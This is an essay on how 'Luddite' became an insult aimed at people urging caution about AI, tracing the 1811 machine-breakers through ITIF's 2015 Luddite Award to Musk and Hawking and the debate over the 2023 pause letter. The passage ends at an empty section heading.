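# "Luddite" as an insult against caution about AI

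## What the historical Luddites did and how their name became an insult

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and about 1816, in disputes over wages, the quality of goods and the customs of their trades. Their name later became an everyday word for anyone who opposes new technology, usually implying that they do so out of fear, ignorance or self-interest. Since the 1940s people have used the word in disputes over atomic energy, recorded music and newspaper printing. In arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), they use it mostly against people who urge caution, meaning those who want to slow, limit, test or regulate the technology because of its risks. Enthusiasts for fast AI development have also coined the insult "decel", short for "decelerationist".

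### The machine-breaking

The Luddite rebellion began in Nottinghamshire in March 1811 among the framework knitters, who made stockings and lace on hand-worked machines called stocking frames. Over the next two years it spread to the woollen districts of Yorkshire and the cotton districts of Lancashire. Britain was at war with Napoleon, work was scarce and prices were high. The knitters had served years-long apprenticeships, and many worked at home or in small shops and set their own hours. In NPR's *Get with the times — here's what a 'Luddite' means today* (2026), Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who wrote a history of the rebellion, says employers brought in wider and faster machines, used them to push down prices and quality, and cut wages by having unskilled workers run them.

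Before they broke machines, the knitters appealed to their employers through letters in the Nottingham newspapers. Luddites also drew up formal petitions, held public protests and wrote to officials and industrialists, according to the National Archives, though people mainly remember the machine-breaking. They had no union to bargain for them, and most could not vote.

The Luddites smashed different machines in different regions. In the Midlands they broke the wide knitting frames that employers used to produce cheap, inferior goods. In Yorkshire the croppers, skilled men who trimmed the nap from woollen cloth, attacked the gig mills and shearing frames that finished cloth mechanically. In Lancashire handloom weavers attacked steam-powered looms. The victims were not all factory owners. A reward poster in the National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* describes how a crowd of masked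 men with pistols, hammers and clubs entered George Ball's house at Lenton, near Nottingham, at about ten at night, beat him and broke five stocking frames. Ball was himself a framework knitter and owned four of the five frames.

Threatening letters signed "Ned Ludd", "Captain Ludd" or "King Ludd" often accompanied the raids. No such leader existed. Kevin Binfield, the literary scholar who edited the Luddites' writings, told NPR that an imaginary commander was more menacing than no commander at all. The earliest reference to Ludd in *Luddite* (2025), an entry on the word-history site Wordorigins, is a report in *The Times* of 16 December 1811 about a letter from "Ned Lud and Co." to a lace manufacturer. The word "Luddites" appeared in the same newspaper six weeks later.

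The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites. The historian Eric Hobsbawm pointed out that this was a larger force than Wellington had led into Portugal in 1808. Courts could already transport frame-breakers to a penal colony, and the Frame-Breaking Act let them impose the death penalty. It became law on 20 March 1812, despite Lord Byron's speech against it in the House of Lords. National Geographic's *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally* recounts that a special commission at York sentenced 17 Luddites to hang in January 1813 and sent others to Australia. Three of the hanged men had ambushed a mill owner, William Horsfall, and shot him dead. The movement faded after the York trials, though scattered attacks continued until about 1816.

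### Did they oppose machines?

The most influential account of the dispute comes from the historian E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963). In a passage that Loeb quotes at length in *Warding Off General Ludd*, Thompson wrote that the dispute was over "the 'freedom' of the capitalist to destroy the customs of the trade", whether through new machinery, the factory system, or unrestricted competition that beat down wages and undermined standards of work. On this reading, the Luddites were fighting over the terms on which employers used machines, and broke the machines because they were within reach. Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot".

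The age of the stocking frame supports Thompson. As the novelist Thomas Pynchon pointed out in an essay on the word "Luddite", the frame dated from 1589, so the knitters of 1811 had lived with it all their lives, as had their grandparents. Most of the knitters earned their living on one. Fear of new inventions therefore cannot explain why they smashed frames. Binfield says only that the Luddites were not "universally technophobes".

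The word "universally" matters there, because some of the evidence points the other way. In January 1812 *The Times* reported that Ludd was threatening to destroy "all frames without exception", after a weekend in which at least sixty were broken. The newspaper was hostile, and people often threaten more than they intend to do. The Yorkshire evidence seems to me harder to explain away, because a shearing frame did the cropper's own job. I find it hard to think of terms on which he would have welcomed it, short of being paid as though it were not there. Much the same is true of a handloom weaver faced with a steam loom.

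Merchant's summary is that the workers hated how employers used the machinery, not the machinery itself. This fits Nottingham better than Huddersfield. Some Luddites wanted particular machines gone, but nobody has shown that they objected to machines in general.

### How the name became an insult

Ned Ludd's own reputation declined first. In the version that the *Nottingham Review* printed in 1811, as Binfield retells it, Ludd was an apprentice who took a hammer to his frame because his master expected too much of him. Later versions portrayed him as a lunatic. The *Oxford English Dictionary* described him breaking two frames in 1779 in "a fit of insane rage", words first printed at least 68 years after the supposed event. Webster's Revised Unabridged Dictionary, *Luddite* (1913), calls him "a half-witted man" and his followers "riotous persons".

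Merchant told National Geographic that the Luddites got their bad reputation because they lost, and because the state wanted them to look foolish and had influence over many newspapers. This explains the tone of the 1913 Webster's entry but not when the modern insult arose, since the entry still defined the word only as a name for the rioters of 1811–17. Wordorigins found no use of the word for opponents of technology in general until 1947, and dates the great rise in its use to the decades after 1960, when computers were spreading. It gives a 300-fold increase by 2000, based on Google's count of words in scanned books, which it treats as a rough guide.

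The earliest general use of "Luddite" that Wordorigins gives is from 1947, when George Sokolsky, a columnist in the *Houston Chronicle*, wrote that he was not suggesting "a Luddite attitude toward atomic energy", and then asked for more regard for its social consequences. He was urging caution and expected to be called a Luddite for it. That October the *Washington Post* compared James Petrillo, head of the American musicians' union, to King Ludd for his campaign against phonographs and juke boxes. The newspaper added that, unlike the handweavers, few of his members were in danger of starving.

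Twelve years later the British physicist and novelist C. P. Snow made the insult intellectually respectable. In *The Two Cultures*, a lecture at Cambridge, Snow (1959) divided educated people into scientists, who "had the future in their bones", and a literary culture that wished the future did not exist. In the section now headed *Intellectuals as natural Luddites* (2012), he said that western intellectuals outside science had "never tried, wanted, or been able to understand" the industrial revolution, and he called literary intellectuals in particular "natural Luddites".

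Snow had a moral argument for this. He said that most people alive in 1959 were underfed and died early, and that scientists were readier than writers to think something could be done about it. Disdain for industry, in his view, was easy for people who already had enough to eat. That is a serious charge, but it hardly applies to the Nottingham knitters of 1811, who understood the industrial revolution firsthand and were worried about feeding themselves.

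Politicians, meanwhile, were using the word about trade unions. At the Labour Party's 1963 conference, its leader, Harold Wilson, told union leaders who had resisted automation, "We have no room for Luddites in the Labor Party." That is the wording in Time's *Great Britain*; other reports have "the Socialist Party". Wilson did not deny that automation would eliminate jobs, and he proposed creating 10 million new ones in a decade.

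By the 1980s union spokesmen were rejecting the label before anyone else in a debate had used it. In January 1986 Rupert Murdoch's newspaper company dismissed about 5,500 striking workers and moved production to a new plant at Wapping, in east London. "Let no one say that the unions are Luddite," Ron Leighton, a Labour member of Parliament and former printer, told the Commons that March, according to the official record (Hansard, 1986). He said that the presses at Wapping were second-hand and 16 years old, and that the new part was computerised typesetting, which the unions already operated by agreement at the *Daily Mirror* and the *Mail on Sunday*. Leighton was not neutral, since the largest print union sponsored him. But the minister who replied defended the government's strike laws and, in the recorded part of his speech, did not dispute what Leighton had said about the machines.

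*Is It O.K. to Be a Luddite?* (Pynchon, 1984), published in the *New York Times Book Review* 25 years after Snow's lecture, addressed the insult directly. Pynchon described Snow's use of the word as polemical, a way to call opponents "politically reactionary and anti-capitalist at the same time". He presented Ned Ludd as a folk hero, admired for standing up to the two things that made the machines powerful, the capital concentrated in each one and the number of people each one could put out of work. He wrote that people still applied the word "with contempt" to anyone with doubts about technology, especially nuclear technology.

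He never quite answered his title's question, though he plainly sympathized with the Luddites. He doubted that computers would attract the hostility that knitting frames had, because writers were eagerly buying word processors. Near the end he wrote that the next thing to watch for was the convergence of research in artificial intelligence, molecular biology and robotics.

A few activists called themselves Luddites in the years that followed. In April 1996 a Second Luddite Congress met in Barnesville, Ohio, and its manifesto described neo-Luddism as passive resistance to consumerism and to the technologies of the computer age. Other people kept using the word as an insult. Dictionary.com now defines a *Luddite* first as one of the machine-breakers and then as anyone "opposed or resistant to new technologies or technological change". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a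 Washington think tank that later gave out mock awards under the name, used nearly the same definition.

### Four claims inside the insult

Some present-day uses of the word are harmless, as when people call themselves Luddites because they cannot find the emojis on their phone (Fortune, 2023). In an argument over policy, calling someone a Luddite can mean that they oppose technology as such, misunderstand it, are protecting an interest, or are bound to lose. Speakers seldom specify which they mean, and evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others.

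In the dictionary sense, a Luddite opposes technology as such. This sense is the easiest to check, by asking whether the person would accept the machine on other terms, at another speed or in another place. Leighton's printers would have, and they said so. The croppers probably would not have accepted the shearing frame, but objecting to one machine is very different from objecting to machinery in general.

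Critics accused the Luddites of misunderstanding economics even in their own time. A pamphlet from the period, which the National Archives reproduce, told spinners and weavers that they had the least right of anyone to complain, since machinery had quadrupled their number. It attributed the increase to the fact that their little children could now earn a living. Most educated people agreed that the workers had their economics wrong. Robert Skidelsky writes in Project Syndicate (2014) that people had some sympathy for the Luddites' plight but none for their arguments. The prevailing view was that machines would put some people out of work for a time but in the long run make the country richer and employ everyone at better wages.

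David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, held that view at first. In 1821 he changed his mind in print and conceded that workers' belief that machinery often hurt them was not simply prejudice. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* (2016) quotes the economist Paul Krugman, who grants that mechanization eventually raised British living standards but doubts that typical workers gained anything in the early stages. He thinks those who had acquired valuable skills were often hurt most. The "Luddite fallacy," as economists call it, is the belief that machines cause lasting unemployment across a whole economy. A knitter who wrongly believed this could still have been right about the next twenty years of his own life. Anyone who accuses a critic of misunderstanding therefore has to say what the critic has got wrong, and over what period.

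The Luddites had an interest to protect, and so did the men who owned the frames. The company at Wapping had one too, and by Leighton's estimate it saved at least £40 million in redundancy pay. A stake in the outcome is a good reason to check someone's argument carefully, but it does not show that the argument is bad.

The last claim is a prediction, and it is persuasive mostly because of what happened to the weavers. Britain had about 250,000 handloom weavers around 1800 and some 7,000 sixty years later, by National Geographic's figures. "Nobody wants to be associated with a loser," Merchant told NPR. The weavers' trade did collapse, but the Luddite movement was suppressed with troops and death sentences. Its defeat is therefore poor evidence that resistance to a technology fails of its own accord, and it doesn't show that the Luddites were wrong. Other restrictions have fared better. ACM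 Ubiquity mentions the Montreal Protocol, under which governments removed ozone-destroying chemicals from commercial use, and asks whether its supporters were Luddites too.

A person can fit some of these descriptions without fitting the others. A Yorkshire cropper in 1812 opposed the shearing frame, had a livelihood to protect and lost, but he understood what the frame would do to him. The Wapping printers also had jobs to protect and lost when their strike collapsed in 1987, but according to Leighton, they did not object to the technology. Calling both Luddites hides this difference. A critic of AI who is called a Luddite may fit all four descriptions, one or none, and each needs its own evidence.

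### The kinds of AI caution

These critics of AI want different things. Some warn that AI could escape human control and destroy humanity. The think tank named the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk among its Luddites in 2015 for saying so. Its award that year also covered objections to weapons that select and kill people without a human decision. Other critics have asked for a pause in training the most powerful systems, or for slower development, with some of the calls for slower development coming from inside the AI companies. Others fear job losses, a worry that the investor and White House adviser David Friedberg called "a Luddite idea" in 2026. Others have local concerns about data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. In June 2026 New York moved closer to a temporary ban on building new ones.

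## The Luddite Awards and the 2015 prize for AI "alarmists"

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which Robert Atkinson founded in 2006, gave the award that named Hawking and Musk. ITIF wants governments to speed up innovation, which it regards as the main source of rising living standards. In January 2015 it launched a mock prize for whoever had done most to hold innovation back, and a year later it gave the prize to people who had warned that AI might destroy humanity. Atkinson explained his use of "Luddite" in several publications between 2013 and 2016, so it is easier to test than most uses of the insult, which are made in passing.

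### Two rounds of voting

ITIF picked ten nominees for each round, published a report on why they deserved the title, and asked the public to vote online for the worst of them. When ITIF (2015) opened the first round on 5 January, it said the nominees had done the most during 2014 "to smash the engines of innovation".

A month later, the winners were Arizona, Michigan, New Jersey and Texas, which had stopped Tesla from opening stores to sell its electric cars directly to customers. They took 34 percent of the vote, according to ITIF (2015). The National Rifle Association came second with 27 percent, for opposing "smart guns" that fire only for an authorized user. Stop Smart Meters, a campaign against digital electricity meters, came third with 15 percent.

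The second round opened on 21 December 2015 with ten new nominees. ITIF (2015) included "alarmists" who were "touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse", and gave Musk and Hawking as examples. Price (2015) reported in *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'*, a story for *The Guardian*, that ITIF put Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates in the same group. On 19 January 2016, ITIF announced that the alarmists had won with 27 percent of the vote.

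In February 2015, ITIF's voters gave the first Luddite Award to four states for getting in the way of Tesla, Elon Musk's company. Musk received the same award eleven months later.

ITIF announced percentages both times but gave no vote totals, so 27 percent could mean thousands of people or a few dozen. The voters were self-selected and picked from a list that ITIF had drawn up, and nearly three quarters of them preferred another nominee. The result is poor evidence of what the public thought about AI. ITIF called the prize annual, but only the 2014 and 2015 rounds are on record, and it is unclear whether a third took place.

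The remarks that annoyed ITIF were a year old by then. Hawking had said late in 2014 that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", and Musk had told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "we are summoning the demon". CIO's *Will A.I. drive the human race off a cliff* quotes both. ITIF named the two men as nominees in December and listed the campaign against autonomous weapons as a separate nominee, which did not win. Some news reports nevertheless linked the men's prize to a July 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, which both had signed, rather than to their earlier remarks. In *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, published in *The Independent*, Bolton (2016) wrote that ITIF had made a veiled reference to the letter and, incorrectly, that it had not directly named the two as nominees.

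### What the nominees had in common

The twenty nominees included a gun lobby, a civil liberties group, the French government and the American paper industry.

| | Nominees for 2014 | Nominees for 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restricting a business | Four US states (Tesla stores); France (Amazon's free shipping on books); New York (Airbnb); Virginia and Nevada (ride-sharing); Vermont (labels on genetically modified food) | Europe, China and others (favoring taxis over car-sharing); the Federal Communications Commission (broadband) |
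| Governments limiting the collection of data | None | Vermont and others (license plate readers); Ohio and others (red light cameras); California's governor (radio chips in driver's licenses); Wyoming (citizen science) |
| Campaigners and lobbies | National Rifle Association (smart guns); Stop Smart Meters; Free Press (broadband rules); Electronic Frontier Foundation (health IT) | Campaigners against autonomous weapons; Center for Food Safety (genetically modified food); the paper industry (electronic labels) |
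| People making predictions | Media and pundits who said robots were killing jobs | "Alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse |

In an essay on the first round, the writer and librarian Zachary Loeb argued that the obvious common element was ITIF's opposition to any attempt to regulate technology, whether it came from a government or a public interest group. He wrote that insulting Luddites was safer than admitting that you reject regulation. The technology site VentureBeat made much the same complaint about the second round, writing that anyone who hinted at the slightest restriction on technology companies became an enemy of the future.

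Loeb is right about most of the list. Eleven of the twenty nominees were governments or their officials, and several of the campaigners wanted new rules. The Federal Communications Commission, for example, had reclassified internet access as a common carrier, a legal category with stricter obligations. Next TV's *ITIF Nominates FCC as Innovation Killer* reported that ITIF had opposed the change.

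His further charge, that ITIF was disguising free-market ideology as a love of innovation, fits less well. Governments themselves buy and use red light cameras, driver's licenses and weapons, and a state that bans red light cameras is mostly restraining its own police and towns. Atkinson also wanted governments to spend more on research, which someone who simply wanted them out of the way would be unlikely to support.

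ITIF's own definition of a Luddite, which Price reported as "someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies", fits the list better. ITIF applied the term with little regard to whether the obstacle was a regulator, a trade association or the gun lobby. Route Fifty's *Did These States Help Stifle Innovation in 2015?* (2015) quoted a statement in which Atkinson attributed such resistance to "misunderstood self-interest or misbegotten ideology". He was making two of the accusations the insult can carry, that the target has an interest to protect and has misunderstood something.

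The definition covers too much. It puts a state that protects car dealers from competition in the same category as a state that worries about police tracking its drivers. The label doesn't help readers judge whether either state had a good reason, which would require looking at car dealing or policing.

The nominees in the last row of the table fit neither ITIF's definition nor Loeb's. ITIF nominated them for their predictions, not for blocking anything.

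The campaigners against autonomous weapons, by contrast, did want a ban. Gizmodo quoted Atkinson's argument against them, which was that robots would strengthen an army while keeping its soldiers out of danger, and that programmers might be able to make the weapons attack only known enemy combatants, which could reduce civilian deaths. Gizmodo's writer granted that robots might save lives on the battlefield, but doubted that they could tell a combatant from a civilian and expected every enemy to build them too. This is an ordinary dispute about weapons policy, with evidence available on both sides. The campaigners' attitude to technology is irrelevant to it, and many of them were AI researchers.

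### Robots and jobs, 2013

Atkinson had been developing the idea for two years before the first vote. In February 2013, Atkinson and Ezell (2013) complained in *Revenge of the Luddites* that America had imported Luddism from Europe along with BMWs and French wine. Their examples of Luddites were opponents of smart meters, people who resisted electronic health records, supporters of strict broadband rules, campaigners for labels on genetically modified food, and writers who said that machines destroyed jobs. All five causes were nominated for the first award in 2015.

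As evidence that the mood had changed, Atkinson and Ezell cited a survey that asked people in more than sixty countries whether technology was good or bad. The net "good" score was 87 percent in China, 62 percent in Japan and 44 percent in the United States. They then discussed what happens "when more Americans see technology as bad than good". But a net score of plus 44 means that far more Americans saw it as good, even if they were less enthusiastic than the Chinese or the Japanese.

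That September ITIF published a much more substantial paper, *Are Robots Taking Our Jobs, or Making Them?* (Miller and Atkinson, 2013). US unemployment was still above 7 percent after the recession of 2008–09, and many commentators blamed automation. Miller and Atkinson called this a "neo-Luddite" narrative. They argued that when a firm buys machines and needs fewer workers for the same output, its costs fall. People then spend the savings on other things, and producing those things creates jobs that replace the lost ones. People who overlook this second step commit what economists call the "lump of labor" fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. Miller and Atkinson added that similar scares had come and gone in the 1930s and the 1950s, and that employment had recovered each time.

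Employment recovered this time too, with unemployment below 4 percent for most of 2019. Commentators who had said in 2013 that the lost jobs were gone for good were wrong. Miller and Atkinson had the better argument about total employment over several years.

Many of their targets, though, were asking a broader question than whether total employment would recover. In the passage they quoted, Paul Krugman argued that technology now displaced and devalued highly educated workers as much as less educated ones, which could be true even if total employment recovered.

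The long-run argument also has a gap, which Miller and Atkinson saw and tried to close. They asked how anyone could know that humans would always be better than machines at enough of the work, and answered mainly that human wants are close to infinite, so there will always be more to produce. But endless wants guarantee demand for goods, not for human labor if machines can make those goods more cheaply. Miller and Atkinson allowed that "22nd century robots" might one day supplement human workers, so their confidence about jobs depended partly on a forecast that very capable machines were about a century away. Atkinson would rely on the same forecast when he discussed whether AI could end the world.

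The 2013 report also shows how loosely ITIF used the label. Miller and Atkinson defined a Luddite as someone who actively opposes a technology and wants to "smash the machine", at least figuratively, not just someone who resists adopting it. Yet their examples of people who had picked up the neo-Luddite idea included Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz, both Nobel laureates in economics, the judge Richard Posner, and President Obama, who had observed that people now use cash machines instead of bank tellers. In the remarks they quoted, none of these people asked anyone to stop using a machine.

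One passage by Miller and Atkinson is more generous to the Luddites than anything in the awards. They wrote that the New Deal's overtime and child labor laws grew partly out of fears that machines would take people's work. They called most of these protections fundamental human rights and said that "Luddite concerns" had been instrumental in making them law. If so, at least some Luddite concerns have improved people's lives.

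### The argument against AI warnings

Atkinson's first argument against the alarmists, in the nominees' report, was that it was too early to worry about machines becoming fully autonomous. He wrote that whether this would ever happen was debatable, but that it should not be debatable that it was "a long, long way off (more like a century than a decade)".

Atkinson also argued that popular culture had been teaching audiences to fear evil machines for two hundred years. The previous year alone had brought *Ex Machina*, a new *Terminator* and an *Avengers* film with a digital villain. When famous scientists gave similar warnings, he said, they frightened the public and the people who set research budgets. He asked what legislator would want to go down in history as godfather of the technology that wiped out humanity. He wrote that the campaign against AI could "dry up funding for AI research",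 apart from money for controlling it. The Kurzweil Library's *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’* (2015) reproduced this part of his argument.

The last step in the argument was that less research would mean less AI, and less AI would mean slower growth in productivity, jobs and wages. When Atkinson announced the result in January, he concluded that "we should be accelerating AI development, not raising fears about its destructive potential".

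In the same statement, he said of Musk and Hawking, "Do we think either of them personally are Luddites? No, of course not," and called them pioneers of science and technology. He also said it was hard to think of anyone who had invested as much as Musk in AI research, including research on safety. But he complained that they had given "aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite impulse in society.

This changes what the award was for. ITIF had defined a Luddite by what the person seeks, and Atkinson agreed that Musk and Hawking were not seeking to hold technology back. He was giving them the prize for the effect he expected their words to have on others. That may be a fair criticism, since a person can do harm by exaggerating a danger, whatever his intentions. But it is fair only if the warnings were exaggerated and did scare away funding, and calling the speakers Luddites is not evidence of either.

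Atkinson had also heard the warnings in a calmer form, at a panel ITIF held on 30 June 2015 on whether superintelligent computers were a threat to humanity. *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares* (Krakovna, 2015) lists the speakers as Atkinson, the AI researchers Stuart Russell, Manuela Veloso and Ronald Arkin, and Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies how to keep very capable AI under control. Soares told the audience that "the call to action is not, 'Stop doing AI'", according to FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* He complained that billions of dollars a year went into making machines more capable while people spent very little time on making them safe. According to ITIF's published summary (2015), Atkinson agreed that work on safety precautions should already be happening.

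Six months before the nominations, Atkinson and the people he would nominate agreed that safety research should continue, but they disagreed about how prominently anyone should discuss the reason for it.

### Russell and Tegmark's answer

Russell and Max Tegmark, a physicist and the president of the Future of Life Institute, replied on Christmas Eve, after the nomination but before the result. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had published the open letter on autonomous weapons and an earlier one supporting research to keep AI beneficial. In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, Russell and Tegmark (2015) wrote that managing the effects of powerful technologies was "not Luddism, but common sense".

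Russell and Tegmark's best argument concerns timing. Atkinson had reasoned that worrying about advanced AI was premature because it was far away. They answered that the hardest safety questions might take decades to solve, in which case researchers should start decades ahead. Whether it is too early to start depends on how long the preparations will take as well as how far away the danger is, and Atkinson had not addressed the time needed to prepare.

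They also objected to his saying that the date should not be debatable. Recent surveys of AI researchers had produced estimates ranging from never to not very far off. Atkinson's forecast covers a century, most of which is still ahead in 2026, so nobody can call it false yet. But AI has advanced much faster than he expected, and his certainty about the date looks less justified now than it did then.

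Russell and Tegmark's reply relied heavily on famous names. Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, and Norbert Wiener, the founder of control theory, had both said that machines more capable than humans could be a problem. Russell and Tegmark wrote that if Turing, Wiener, Gates and Musk were Luddites, "then the word has lost its meaning". This refutes the insult in its dictionary sense, since nobody can seriously maintain that Turing opposed technology as such. It does not show that the warnings were correct, because eminent engineers have been wrong about the future before, and Atkinson had already granted that the men he was criticizing were eminent.

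They compared the AI researchers who wanted a weapons ban with the biologists and chemists who had supported the bans on biological and chemical weapons. Biology and chemistry continued to flourish after those bans, which answers Atkinson's fear that a ban would hurt the field of AI. The comparison doesn't show whether governments could enforce a ban on software as well as they enforce one on nerve gas.

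Russell and Tegmark wrote that the aim of their movement was "not to slow down AI research" but to make sure that it could continue. They denied the charge but conceded its premise, that anyone who did want to slow AI research would need to justify it. This position was easy to hold in 2015, when hardly anyone in the field was asking for a slowdown. Seven years later, Tegmark's institute published a letter calling for a pause and could no longer use this defense.

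### What happened to the money

Atkinson's claim about research funding is his easiest to check. Russell and Tegmark said it was already proving wrong, because the field had attracted more investment than ever over the previous two years, while the debate about AI risk heated up. Their main example was OpenAI, which Musk and others had founded that month as a nonprofit with a pledge of $1 billion.

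Two years of rising investment is not much evidence, and OpenAI's donors eventually gave only a small part of the $1 billion they had pledged. But investment kept rising. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and far more later. By 2025 the largest American technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers and equipment, much of it for AI.

These sums are private, however, and Atkinson's argument was partly about legislators, who might have been frightened into cutting research grants even while companies kept investing. Instead, Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021 and set up a program to coordinate and expand federal AI research. Many legislators have since worried about AI in public, but they have shown no sign of embarrassment about funding it.

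Atkinson had raised the possibility that funding would dry up, but it grew enormously. A defender of Atkinson could say that it would have grown even faster without the warnings from Musk and Hawking. Nobody can rule that out, but it is a much weaker claim than his suggestion that funding could dry up.

He also wrongly feared that funding would sustain research on controlling AI while research on building it withered. Russell and Tegmark counted $10 million from Musk and $15 million from the Leverhulme Foundation for research on beneficial AI. OpenAI's pledge was forty times those two sums combined. OpenAI's stated purpose was to benefit humanity, but it set out to do so by building AI.

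Fear of AI seems to have brought money into the field. Musk responded to his fears about AI partly by helping to start a laboratory that built it. In an article of 29 December 2015 that TechCentral republished, Andrew Maynard, who directed a center on risk and innovation at Arizona State University, wrote that Musk had answered his own fears by "accelerating the development of AI", in the hope that wider involvement would make it more responsible. Maynard thought this cast serious doubt on ITIF's label. Musk's response also suggests that fear can have the opposite effect from the one Atkinson expected, at least on rich and ambitious people, who may want to develop a technology first if they are told it could change everything.

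### "Count me in" and the Golden Fleece

Maynard's article is better known for its last line. He wrote that good innovation demands a willingness to ask questions and challenge assumptions, and "if that's what it means to be a Luddite, count me in". He meant that any responsible scientist would be a Luddite by that definition, not that he opposed technology.

His evidence came from *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a 2002 European Environment Agency report with a 2013 follow-up. It describes products such as asbestos and PCBs, a family of toxic industrial chemicals, which did great damage because people ignored or overlooked early signs of harm. Maynard also pointed to a meeting that the American, Chinese and British science academies had held that same December. Its organizers said it would be irresponsible to edit inheritable human genes in the clinic until researchers had resolved the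 safety questions, and nobody called the academies Luddites for this caution.

The asbestos comparison shows that ignoring a good warning can do great harm, but not whether the warning about AI was a good one. Doctors who warned about asbestos had seen patients with damaged lungs, whereas Hawking was warning about a machine that did not exist. Maynard's case is strongest as a reply to ITIF's general view that society needs more "risk-taking and faith in the future" (ITIF, 2015). It is weaker as a defense of what Musk and Hawking had said.

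Maynard (2023) returned to the award in *Afraid you’ll lose your job to ChatGPT?*, when ChatGPT brought the subject back. He wrote that Musk and Gates were rejecting the belief that every technological advance is good for society in the end, not technology itself.

The other replies were mostly about manners and motives. In ACM Ubiquity, Lewis Perelman, who had written on innovation for a US Commerce Department workshop, compared the prize with the Golden Fleece Awards. Senator William Proxmire gave these out monthly from 1975 to 1988 to embarrass people he thought wasted public money, often scientists with government grants. Ed Catmull, a co-founder of Pixar, thought the fear of public ridicule had made researchers less willing to take risks. Perelman found it ironic that an institute devoted to innovation had borrowed a device that people blamed for stifling it.

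He shared ITIF's impatience with scares about vaccines and genetically modified food, but he wrote that the honest response to a bad argument was to point out its errors, and that labeling people was a way of "curtailing debate". Atkinson could fairly reply that he had also pointed out errors, since ITIF published a report along with the label. But the label reached far more people than the reasons did. Headlines around the world called Musk and Hawking Luddites, and probably few readers went on to the argument about legislators and research budgets.

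Perelman used the tactic himself. He said that, to his knowledge, Atkinson had made no substantive contribution to science or technology, and he suggested that ITIF was currying favor with the few technology companies that provided most of its money.

ITIF takes money from the industry. As of July 2026, its *Our Supporters* listed Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Uber, the AI company Anthropic and Musk's own SpaceX among the organizations that had given more than $10,000 in the past year. The donors in 2015 may have been different. Still, companies of this kind stood to gain from several of the causes the awards promoted, as Amazon did from free shipping and Uber from ride-sharing. That is a reason to read ITIF's reports with care, but Atkinson's forecast about research funding failed for reasons unrelated to who paid him.

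Several journalists who objected to the award did not object to the insult in general. The writer at Gizmodo thought that most of the other nominations made sense and complained only about the two that concerned AI. Patel, in *Tech Think Tank Gives Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking Annual 'Luddite Award'*, thought that fears of an AI apocalypse were premature and that the open letters fed them, but also that calling people Luddites got in the way of a discussion worth having early. He added that the other nine nominees seemed to deserve the prize more. WBUR's *Blinded By The Shiny New Thing* (2016) expressed surprise that anyone could call Musk a Luddite when his company had just landed a rocket. These writers objected largely because they thought ITIF had chosen the wrong people. A critic of AI without Musk's record in technology could not have used this defense. Loeb was unusual in rejecting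 the insult for everyone.

### From "Luddite" to "techno-panic"

Five months after the award, ITIF published a fuller statement of its case. In *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths About the Future*, Atkinson (2016) rejected five beliefs about AI: that it would destroy most jobs, make people stupid, end privacy, enable bias and abuse, and exterminate humanity. As he had in December, he argued that fear would lead policymakers to slow AI down, which would mean lower incomes and slower progress in health care and the environment.

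He repeated the 2013 argument about jobs and went further, predicting that AI would have no effect on the overall number of jobs. He wrote that AI would in most cases be less biased than people, and that when a system did discriminate, it was following human instructions or reflecting biased data. The second claim is true, but explaining how the harm happens gives no comfort to the person who suffers it. He dismissed the risk of extinction, writing that people would be lucky to get machines clever enough to make them a sandwich.

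His reasons for this last view were that computer chips were improving more slowly and that progress in AI "outside of deep learning" was relatively modest. That was a reasonable description of 2016, but deep learning, which trains layered networks on large amounts of data, is the method behind ChatGPT and most of the progress in AI since then.

His other reason was that humans would stay in control of any very intelligent machine, because "we would never build them unless they are largely safe", as with every other product on the market. He assumed that the builders could tell whether the machine was safe, which Russell and Soares doubted. He also overlooked the products on Maynard's list, such as asbestos, which companies sold for decades.

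Atkinson urged policymakers to follow what he called the innovation principle, which meant assuming that AI will be fundamentally good and dealing with risks "if and when they arise" instead of slowing the technology in advance. For most risks this is sensible advice. If an AI system recommends bad films or even makes bad loan decisions, someone can notice and correct it. The rule fails for extinction, the one danger the alarmists had been talking about, because nobody would be left to correct it. Atkinson also did not apply the rule consistently. At the end of the summary he asked for much more public money for AI research, including research to make AI safer and more secure, which means working on some risks before they arise.

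Atkinson has not changed his mind about the economics. In November 2023 he told a US Senate forum that dystopian predictions about jobs were wrong and that change would probably be gradual (Atkinson, 2023). Two years later, in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, Atkinson (2025) turned to the history behind the insult. He argued that it is contested at best whether ordinary British workers waited more than fifty years to benefit from industrialization. If he is right, the historical Luddites had less cause to fear for their children than Krugman supposed.

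His vocabulary did change. The summary of the 2016 report describes critics of AI as "technophobic" and gripped by a "techno-panic", but does not use the word "Luddite". The term "techno-panic" shifted attention from the critics' character to the history of earlier scares, and ITIF's center for data policy later based a whole report on it.

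## The 2023 pause letter and the argument from past technology scares

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, had told ITIF in 2015 that his movement did not aim to slow AI research, but now it did, at least for the largest models. Many opponents replied by pointing to printing presses, phonographs and other inventions that had once frightened people.

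### What the institute asked for

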